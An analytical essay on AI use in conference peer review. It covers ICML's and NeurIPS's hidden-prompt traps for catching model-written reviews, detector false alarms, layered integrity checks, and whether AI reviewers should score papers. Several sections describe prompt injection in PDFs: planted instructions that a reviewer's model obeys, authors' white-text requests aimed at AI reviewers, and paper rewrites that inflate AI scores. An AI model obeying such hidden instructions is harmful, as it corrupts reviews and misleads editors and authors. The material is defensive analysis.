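NeurIPS is trying a more direct way to see how reviewers use models. According to its *AI reviewing experiment*, the conference gives consenting reviewers a model to use on papers whose authors have also agreed, and logs everything the reviewers type and receive. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which conditions produced them. The logs could show whether a reviewer asked the model to explain a proof or to give an opinion of the paper.

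### The hidden phrases at ICML 2026

ICML enforced its ban by exploiting models' tendency to follow hidden instructions, as dishonest authors do. In the post introduced earlier, ICML's organisers explain that they hid instructions in the PDFs they distributed for any model given the PDF to include two particular phrases in its review. They then searched the submitted reviews for both phrases.

They drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, and the random draw is what controls false positives. Suppose the list has $N$ phrases and an honest review happens to contain $k$ of them. The probability that both of the chosen phrases are among those $k$ is

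$$\frac{k(k-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

With $k$ equal to 10, the chance that an honest review matches is about one in 320 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, the chance of at least one false match would be less than 0.0002. ICML's figure is 0.0001. The list of phrases has to be long because there are so many reviews. Rao and colleagues also tested a version with only 1,200 possible phrases, each equally likely. An honest review could then match by chance as often as once in 1,200, which would allow up to 44 false accusations across 53,000 reviews.

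The calculation assumes that the reviewer doesn't know the phrases. A reviewer who found the hidden text might quote it in a complaint to the chair, so a person read every flagged review to rule this out. These flags were the easiest kind to check, because the person only had to see how the review used the phrases.

Published counts of the people affected differ, partly because ICML corrected its post on March 26. The earlier version attributed the 497 rejected papers to 506 "reciprocal reviewers", authors who review because their submission must supply a reviewer.

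| Count | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 795 | Reviews flagged under the ban |
| 506 | Reviewers who wrote them |
| 398 | Those of the 506 who were reciprocal reviewers for a current submission |
| 108 | The others, who had no such submission for ICML to reject |
| 497 | Papers rejected because of the 398 |

The number of papers exceeds 398 because some people were the reciprocal reviewer for more than one. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of those under the ban, which is why both percentages circulate. argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical blog post, says that ICML rejected every paper by a flagged reviewer. The organisers say it rejected only those for which the person was the designated reciprocal reviewer.

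ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. Some area chairs then had to find replacements. The rejections also affected co-authors, who may have known nothing about how a colleague wrote a review.

The method catches little besides directly copied model output. A reviewer can avoid detection by removing the instructions, rewriting the output, or using a model only to understand the paper. The model may also ignore the instructions, though most models followed them more than 80% of the time in ICML's tests before the deadline. However, Rao and colleagues found that more than 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another model paraphrased them.

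The 1.5% of reviews that ICML flagged can't be compared directly with the 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who admitted using an LLM, because one figure counts reviews and the other counts people. About 63% of ICML's nearly 18,000 reviewers worked under the ban, so the 506 reviewers flagged were roughly 4.5% of that group. If the survey's respondents were typical, the method seems to have identified perhaps one in six of the reviewers who broke the ban.

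The 795 reviews also show that hidden text in a PDF can pass through a reviewer's chatbot into a review submitted to a real conference, so an instruction hidden by an author could have done the same.

### The dispute at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS allows reviewers to use only a model it has approved, and only on certain papers. In 2026 its organisers also put hidden instructions in the papers they sent out for review (The Transmitter, *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). Some reviewers found the instructions and objected.

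Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, had eight papers to review. When he converted one from PDF to Word, as he sometimes does, hidden text became visible. He took it for an attempt by the authors to manipulate the review and rejected the paper. He withdrew the accusation after he found similar text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it on Reddit.

His mistake was reasonable, because NeurIPS strictly prohibits authors from using prompt injection. The authors would have had trouble defending themselves, since the text was not in the file they had uploaded. Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. The organisers said they were telling every reviewer who noticed the text not to penalise the paper, but this can't help when a reviewer lowers the score without telling them.

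Auer also objects, more broadly, that setting a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that unpaid reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same text in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own submission. She calls the trap a "poor mechanism" that may filter out some problem papers but that puts the blame on reviewers for wider faults in the system.

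Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and a co-author of the method, defends its use as "viable and feasible". He says it identified hundreds of people who had broken a rule, and reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of copied AI reviews. He has an obvious interest in the method, but several respondents to the ICML survey also praised it, though they called it already obsolete because reviewers and newer models could get round it.

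Shah's argument is stronger for ICML than for NeurIPS. ICML penalized only reviewers who had agreed to a complete ban, and the practice was public for almost the entire review period. ICML also published how it controlled false positives. NeurIPS declined to discuss its instructions in detail, saying that doing so would make them less effective. The phrases that The Transmitter quotes are ordinary, and a human reviewer might well write them. If NeurIPS used a few common phrases instead of drawing rare ones at random for each paper, ICML's error calculation would not apply, and a match would be much weaker evidence.

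The practice also conflicts with the defences against hidden text. A scanner run on the distributed files would flag every paper, and software that strips hidden text would remove the organisers' instructions along with any the author added. A model that resists injected instructions will not follow the organisers' either, so the method should catch fewer people as models get better at resisting them. A few ICML reviewers reported using LLMs to look for prompt injections in submissions, which could lead them to accuse innocent authors.

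A venue can avoid some of these problems by scanning each upload before adding its own hidden text. It could also tell reviewers that their copies may contain text from the organisers, and ask them to report any hidden text to the chairs without changing the score. This makes the method less secret, but ICML still caught 506 people after the method had become public.

### The author's right to answer

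Auer's case shows why a flag should only be a reason to investigate. The file did contain a hidden instruction, as flagged, but the conclusion about the authors was wrong. They could have cleared themselves by pointing to their original upload if someone had told them about the accusation and shown them the text.

When NeurIPS investigates plagiarism or collusion, it notifies the people involved and considers their response before the programme chairs make a final decision. It sends papers flagged for ethical concerns to a separate committee, which can't reject a paper itself. Authors see the committee's comments and can respond. Handling integrity flags the same way would separate the person who raises a concern from the one who decides.

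The conference's track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field, gave many authors less opportunity to respond. NeurIPS (2026) explains in a blog post that the track required papers to be substantially human-written. Its chairs ran Pangram on passages of about 100 words and scored each paper by the share classed as AI text. They rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18.4%) and ordinarily allowed no appeal. A score of at least 90% was enough to reject 77 of these. The others had lower thresholds because of additional evidence, such as an author's statement that they had not used AI. Another 123 papers, with scores between 80% and 90%, faced rejection unless their authors could show they had followed the rule.

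Those authors had to supply a version history with drafts from before and after the AI edits, and show that the AI had added no substantive content. An honest author who had kept no drafts would struggle to do this. The chairs argue that the burden of proving proper use should fall on authors who use AI extensively, not on the research community. That is a fair argument about who should keep records, but it doesn't justify denying an appeal to the authors with the highest scores, since a detector can be wrong at any score.

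The chairs tested the detector, Pangram, for false alarms. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release had half or more of its text classed as AI-written. The chairs also had a model edit ten short human-written passages in ways the policy allowed, and Pangram flagged none of the results. But with only ten passages, the true false-alarm rate for a given kind of edit could be as high as about a quarter. One of the lower thresholds applied to authors who already had another paper rejected, so a false alarm on one paper could make a second rejection more likely.

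### Who receives the false flags

An overall false-alarm rate can hide very unequal treatment of reviewers. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of reviews might flag everyone's work one time in a hundred, or everything written by one person in a hundred. Rao and colleagues argue that detectors based on writing style tend towards the second outcome, because someone who naturally writes like an LLM will do so every time. They did not measure how often this happens. ICML's random phrases largely avoid the problem, because a false match depends on which phrases are drawn and hardly at all on the reviewer's style.

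The best evidence that detectors misjudge some people more than others concerns those who use LLMs for editing. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classed human-written reviews as AI-written if an LLM had polished them. Even a low error rate would produce hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference. People writing in a second language may rely more on such editing, so they probably face a higher risk of being wrongly accused, but the evaluation compared kinds of text and didn't test for differences between groups of writers.

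*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* examines 58 ICLR 2026 reviews that authors had alleged were AI-generated. The detector Pangram classed 86.2% of them as fully AI-generated and 3.4% as fully human-written. This agreement supports most of the allegations, but it doesn't prove that either the authors or the detector were right, because both may have relied on the same stylistic features.

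Information about a paper's authors can also bias a model's output. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) varied the affiliation, gender, seniority and publication history shown to AI reviewers, and found that the reviews consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. The study didn't test whether integrity flags are biased in the same way, but it is a good reason to hide names and affiliations from any model that raises such flags.

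No known study has compared how often integrity checks wrongly flag papers by different groups of authors. Venues could collect this evidence by recording which flags they later clear and comparing the rates of cleared flags by authors' language background, country and career stage. They would also need to check a random sample of flags independently, because authors who don't appeal may be innocent.

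## Combining the checks into one review process

Each kind of check misses papers that another might catch. A file scanner can't recognise invented results, and a citation lookup doesn't detect white text. Running several checks on every submission helps only if they miss different papers and a flag can delay an acceptance. AAAI and two venues for AI-written research have run parts of a combined process. No known venue has measured how many fabricated papers its whole process catches.

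### One submission from upload to decision

Suppose the germination study described earlier reports invented data for all 240 seeds. The manuscript also contains a white-text request for a favourable review and cites a paper that doesn't exist. No venue is known to run all the steps below.

The venue stores a hash of the uploaded PDF and scans the file before adding anything to it. The scanner finds the white sentence, and software makes a copy without it. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a similar first step, in which software removes white text, zero-size text and invisible characters, deletes identifying metadata, and logs what it removed and where. Reviewers in that process never see the log. In the germination case, the cleaned copy goes to every reviewer, while the original and the log go to an integrity editor. Only this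 editor may stop the paper at this point, because some hidden text is innocent. The author blames a co-author for the sentence, so the editor flags the paper and lets the review continue.

Citation lookup comes next because it takes little effort and doesn't require an expert in the subject. The program finds no match for one reference, and a staff member confirms that the work doesn't exist. The staff member sends a note to the area chair, who may reject the paper, as ICLR would, but chooses to ask for a correction.

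The AI reviewer then reads the cleaned copy. It doesn't receive the flags, because if it did, the chair couldn't tell whether its doubts were independent of them. It sends its comments to the chair but can't stop the paper or clear a flag. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing manuscripts, limits its AI reviewers in the same way. They may point out gaps and recommend revisions, but only a person can approve the science or release the manuscript. Human reviewers also read the cleaned copy, and they see the AI review only after submitting their own.

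The citations in the AI review also need to be checked. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewing, found that general-purpose models failed to produce verifiable citations, and recommended that humans check the citations. AAAI's system, which could search the web, did much better. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 of its reviews and found that all the cited works existed, although one citation named the wrong venue.

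The germination paper gets good scores, so the chair requests a provenance check. This check suits papers near acceptance, papers with an open flag, and papers in fields such as medicine, where a false result could injure someone. The author sends a spreadsheet of daily counts but has no photographs, notebook or receipt for the seeds. The person who asked for the records reports what the author supplied and what was missing. Missing records don't prove fabrication, so this person can't reject the paper, but the chair can hold it until the author explains.

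A senior editor reads the reviews, the flags and the author's replies, then rejects the paper because nothing outside the manuscript supports its main result. That reason is easier to defend than a finding of fraud, which would need an investigation.

The venue records the file's hash, the model and prompt versions, the output of each check, and who cleared or confirmed each flag and why. An author who appeals can then see what happened. The venue can keep this record without the model's provider keeping the paper. AAAI saved logs from every stage of its AI reviews, and its agreement with OpenAI prevented OpenAI from storing any of the text.

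The health-science design returns papers to their authors at two points, after the automated checks and at the editor's stage. This helps honest authors correct mistakes but lets dishonest ones learn what the checks detect. A venue could show authors the suspicious text or reference without revealing the detector's score, and limit the number of resubmissions.

### Score-flag coupling

A flag that appears only in the comments may have no effect on the decision. Suppose three AI reviewers give a paper 8, 7 and 7, and acceptance requires an average of at least 7. The average is 7.33, so the paper passes even if one reviewer writes that the results look invented. If that reviewer also took a point off for the suspicion, the average would be exactly 7 and the paper would still pass.

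Under score-flag coupling, the flag puts the paper on hold. Reviewing continues and the scores stay as they are, but the venue can't accept the paper until a senior person has examined the evidence and cleared the flag. If that person acts promptly, the only harm to an innocent author is a delay.

There is better evidence for the problem than for this solution. In *BadScientist*, the panel accepted at least 30 of 100 papers despite a concern in one of the reviews. Findings can also be lost before anyone reads them. AAAI's system had a separate stage to check for faults in how a paper presented its significance. In a test with 154 planted faults of this kind, that stage found 82, but the final review mentioned only 69. The venue's software should therefore store each flag in a separate field, so that no later summary can drop it.

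Publishers have had similar trouble acting on warnings. According to HighWire Press, a company that serves publishers, Springer linked 8,432 submissions to a single paper mill (a business that sells fabricated papers) but published nearly 80 of them, about 1%, despite detection. If Springer detected them before publication, a compulsory hold might have stopped them.

Jiang and colleagues propose coupling along with several other measures. Venues would disclose their use of AI to authors and reviewers, log all model inputs, outputs and evidence, and have a person handle every flagged paper. Authors would be presumed innocent and could appeal. Venues would also track false alarms, missed cases, reviewers' workload and the results of appeals, and adjust their thresholds accordingly. *BadScientist* tested none of these proposals.

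Coupling could fail if most flags are wrong. At the false-alarm rate measured for o3, a venue would hold almost half of its sound papers, and senior reviewers would soon clear flags without much thought. Perhaps a noisy check should trigger only a second check, and a venue should hold a paper only on evidence that a person can verify, such as a hidden sentence or a nonexistent reference.

### What two checks catch together

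In this example, a venue receives 10,000 submissions, of which 200 are bad. Check A catches 80% of the bad submissions and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Check B catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%. The venue can flag a paper if either check does, or only if both do. For the table, we assume that the checks' errors are independent and that a person needs 30 minutes to examine each flagged paper.

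| Rule | Bad papers caught | Sound papers flagged | Precision | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 160 | 980 | 14% | 570 hours |
| B alone | 120 | 490 | 20% | 305 hours |
| Either | 184 | 1,421 | 11% | 803 hours |
| Both | 96 | 49 | 66% | 73 hours |

Under the either rule, a bad paper escapes only if both checks miss it, which happens to 16 bad papers (0.2 × 0.4 = 8%). Of the sound papers, 85.5% pass both checks (0.9 × 0.95), and the remaining 14.5%, or 1,421 papers, are false alarms.

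Independence is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If $a$ and $b$ are the two catch rates and $c$ is the share of bad papers that both checks catch, the either rule catches

$$a + b - c.$$

If the errors are independent, $c$ is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the either rule catches 92%, or 184 papers. If B catches only papers that A already catches, $c$ is 0.6 and the either rule catches 160, the same as A alone. The venue would then spend about 220 hours on B's additional false alarms (if those are still independent) without finding any more papers. If $c$ were 0.4, the lowest it could be, the two checks would catch all 200. Checks that look for different things, such as hidden text and invented citations, might overlap less than independent checks would.

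A venue could combine the two rules by first examining the 145 papers with two flags, which would find 96 bad ones in about 73 hours. The other 1,460 flagged papers contain 88 bad ones and would take 730 hours. With score-flag coupling, the venue has to examine only the flagged papers that would otherwise be accepted. If these were a quarter of all flagged papers, the either rule would take about 200 hours instead of 800. But no one would then investigate fabricated papers rejected for low scores, and their authors could submit them elsewhere.

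### Why checks fail together

Two checks that use the same model are likely to miss the same papers, and using models from different companies only partly solves this. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) found an average correlation of 0.48 between the scores of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some agreement is desirable, since good reviewers should agree about good papers. However, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann and colleagues) reports a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Noise in the human scores lowers the second correlation, but the gap suggests that the models also share preferences that human reviewers don't.

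Zhou and colleagues found that hidden instructions that worked on one AI reviewer also worked on others, so a second model is a weaker safeguard than it appears. A rule-based program differs more from the first model than another model does. *PaperClaw* (2026) describes a paper-writing system that pairs a language model with a checker that contains no model, so no instruction in the text can make the checker overlook an error. Such a checker can only test for what its rules cover, such as missing references or a breach of the page limit.

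If several checks share a text extractor, one extraction error can disable them all. If the extractor skips a page of references, for example, neither the citation lookup nor an AI reviewer that relies on its output will receive them. If the scanner and the AI reviewer use different extractors, the reviewer may receive text that was not scanned. When given a PDF, OpenAI's models process both the extracted text and an image of each page, so a venue that sends them the original PDF but scans only its own extractor's output has not checked everything they process. The venue should scan the exact input that the model will receive.

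A later check can also miss what an earlier one left out. At AAAI, a second model inspected the AI reviews for problems, including ethical concerns about the papers. It saw the reviews without the papers, so it could only pick up what the first model had written. AAAI also planned to have a model summarise the reviewers' discussion for senior committee members. If the summary left out one reviewer's suspicion, a senior member who relied on it would miss the warning.

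The human reviewer may be the least independent part of the process. More than a fifth of the surveyed ICML reviewers who worked under the ban admitted using an LLM. If a reviewer pastes the paper into the same chatbot that wrote the official AI review, the venue gets much the same opinion twice. If the reviewer has the author's original PDF, the chatbot also receives any hidden text that the venue removed from its own copy. Sending reviewers only the cleaned copy keeps that text out of the chatbot, but the venue can still get the same opinion twice.

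### Systems that venues have run

AAAI's 2026 pilot is the largest example. Its AI reviewer examined each paper in five stages, wrote a draft review, criticised it and revised it. Biswas and colleagues ran the five stages on 30% of the papers and inspected the output before processing the rest. A second model checked the finished reviews, and people examined those it flagged. They found several papers that revealed their authors' identities and a few with ethical problems, such as possible breaches of a software licence.

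According to its FAQ, AAAI checked for plagiarism and other violations separately, with automated and partly automated tools. Authors could answer the AI review in their rebuttal and report serious problems in a comment visible only to senior committee members. The system combined AI with conventional software to guard against hidden instructions.

In the published measurements, a single prompt found 42.9% of 783 planted errors, and the full system found 63.9%. This shows that dividing a review into stages can help a model find ordinary scientific faults, but it provides little evidence about detecting fabrication or manipulation.

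Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for AI-led papers, gave its AI reviewers more power. It received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

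The conference also ran two integrity checks. One searched the web for every reference and posted a public notice on any paper with a reference it couldn't find. Bianchi and colleagues estimate that 111 of the 253 papers had no problematic references, so the program flagged the other 142, or 56%. They don't say how many of these flags were correct. The other check scanned for hidden instructions and found two papers containing instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers. The conference accepted neither paper. The check's catch rate is unknown because there is no count of the attempts it missed.

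The process eliminated 174 papers on AI scores alone, and no human expert reviewed those papers to check whether the scores were fair. One lenient model could also easily distort the average. For example, a paper with scores of 3, 3 and 6 would have gone through. Gemini gave an average score of 4.23, compared with 2.30 for GPT-5, and differed from the human experts by an average of 2.73 points on the papers they both scored. The process also had no provenance check, so it could easily miss fabricated claims like those Chen and colleagues later found in the conference's papers.

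aiXiv, a platform for papers and research proposals by AI systems and humans, goes further still. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *aiXiv*, describe a five-stage screen for hidden instructions. It extracts the text with its font sizes, colours and positions, then applies quick rules for suspicious phrases, white text and unusual characters. A language model examines the documents that these rules flag. The system classifies any confirmed manipulation and calculates a risk score, which determines whether to flag the submission before review. After that, five AI reviewers vote, and three votes are enough for acceptance.

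As with the "both" rule above, an instruction is flagged only if the quick rules and the language model both flag it. The model removes false alarms, but it checks only what the rules flag, so it cannot catch an instruction they missed. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed the rules to flag generously. The majority vote offers limited protection against fabrication. If each of the five models accepted 30% of fabricated papers and their errors were independent, the panel would accept 16%. If all five made the same mistakes, it would accept 30%.

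### How to test the whole process

The number of bad papers a combined process catches depends heavily on how much its checks overlap, so it can't be calculated from their separate catch rates alone. A venue should test the complete sequence on one set of papers and run every check on each paper, even if an earlier check has flagged it. The most useful figure for a new check is its catch rate on the bad papers that the others miss. In the example above, A misses 40 bad papers. B would catch 24 of them if the two checks' errors were independent, and none if B caught only papers that A also catches.

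The test set needs many clean papers from the venue's own field. If a process raises no false alarms on $n$ clean papers, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). With 300 papers, this limit is 1%, which would allow 98 false alarms among 9,800 sound submissions. With 3,000 papers, it is 0.1%, or about ten false alarms. The set should include honest papers that are likely to be wrongly flagged, such as scanned documents, papers with translated references and studies that quote hidden instructions.

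The bad papers should cover fabrication and each kind of manipulation separately, because an overall catch rate would depend on how many of each were included. Artificial examples may also be too easy to detect. *Beyond Imitation* reports that human raters found 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions incoherent with the neighbouring sentences, so a model might detect the incoherence instead of the contradiction.

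An adaptive test should give the attackers a description of every check, several attempts and the feedback a real author would get. Zhou and colleagues found that a process that catches standard instructions may miss most of those written to evade it. The attackers should also be free to reword the paper without otherwise altering the file. The results should include how many hours people spent checking flags and how many bad papers the venue would have accepted, because a process can detect a problem and still make the wrong decision.

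Live trials can add evidence about how people respond. EMNLP 2026 shows AI reviews only to authors, after the rebuttal period, so a bad review can't affect a decision. It then asks the authors about the reviews' accuracy and relevance. The NeurIPS 2026 experiment described earlier randomly assigns reviewers to work without a model, with free use of one, or with structured help. Both trials need authors' consent, and authors with something to hide may not give it, so the organisers would have to add fabricated and manipulated test papers to learn how the process handles them.

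Researchers disagree about how much of the process to reveal. Baumann and colleagues want venues to publish their prompts, model versions and other details so that outsiders can audit them. Biswas and colleagues withheld AAAI's exact prompts because authors could use them to design attacks. A venue could let independent auditors see the prompts in confidence and publish the test results. It should still assume that attackers will learn the prompts, since anyone with access to the system could leak them.

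### Whether an AI reviewer should score papers

Baumann and colleagues argue that current AI systems should not write reviews or give scores. They say automated review must at least preserve the diversity of opinion among reviewers and prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the science, and they find that current models do neither.

Their main evidence on the second condition is an experiment with 60 ICLR 2026 submissions. They gave a language model each paper's source file and an AI review, and had it rewrite the paper without running new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and AI reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25. Only one of the four prompts told the model to get around the AI reviewer's safeguards. *Review Arcade* (2026) similarly reports that automated rewriting raised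 the overall score of 36% of papers.

It is unclear how much of the 0.45 points was undeserved, because the rewritten papers may have been better. Baumann and colleagues argue that the changes were mainly stylistic, with more hedging and more words such as "robust", and that some rewrites added interpretations the results didn't support. This is plausible, but they did not have human reviewers compare the original and rewritten papers. *Review Arcade* calls for such a study.

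Baumann and colleagues scored how similar reviews were in wording and content, with 1 meaning identical. AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88, and human reviews averaged 0.81. Similarity is especially a problem for detecting fabrication, because a second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the first one missed.

The best argument for AI scores is that human scores are poor too. In a NeurIPS experiment, other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors vary from person to person and partly cancel out, whereas one rewriting method can raise scores from several models at once. This is persuasive about manipulation, but human errors aren't fully independent either, since several reviewers may believe the same invented table.

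The evidence also conflicts on how informative AI scores are. *Review Arcade* found that they correlated with human scores about as well as human scores correlated with one another, although they were further from the human scores in absolute terms. Baumann and colleagues report a much weaker correlation of 0.15. The two studies may differ in their papers, models and prompts, so a venue would have to measure the agreement for its own system.

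The argument that safeguards are enough is strongest for hidden instructions, which software can often find and remove. It is weak for rewording, because the text is visible and most venues allow authors to use AI for editing. aiXiv's screen would have nothing to remove from a reworded paper, but the AI panel's votes would still decide whether it is accepted. At present, the better arguments are therefore against letting AI scores decide which papers to accept.

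Baumann and colleagues still accept AI for tasks whose results people can quickly verify, such as finding formatting errors and nonexistent references. They would presumably find AAAI's compromise of AI reviews without scores too permissive, since comments can also influence a decision. Researchers are divided. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. In AAAI's survey, however, 61.5% of respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future.

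Better models might eventually meet both conditions. Baumann and colleagues say this still wouldn't justify full automation, because someone has to be accountable when a review is wrong. At AAAI, the committee members who made the decisions were responsible for them. It is unclear who would be responsible if aiXiv's five models accepted a fabricated paper by three votes to two.
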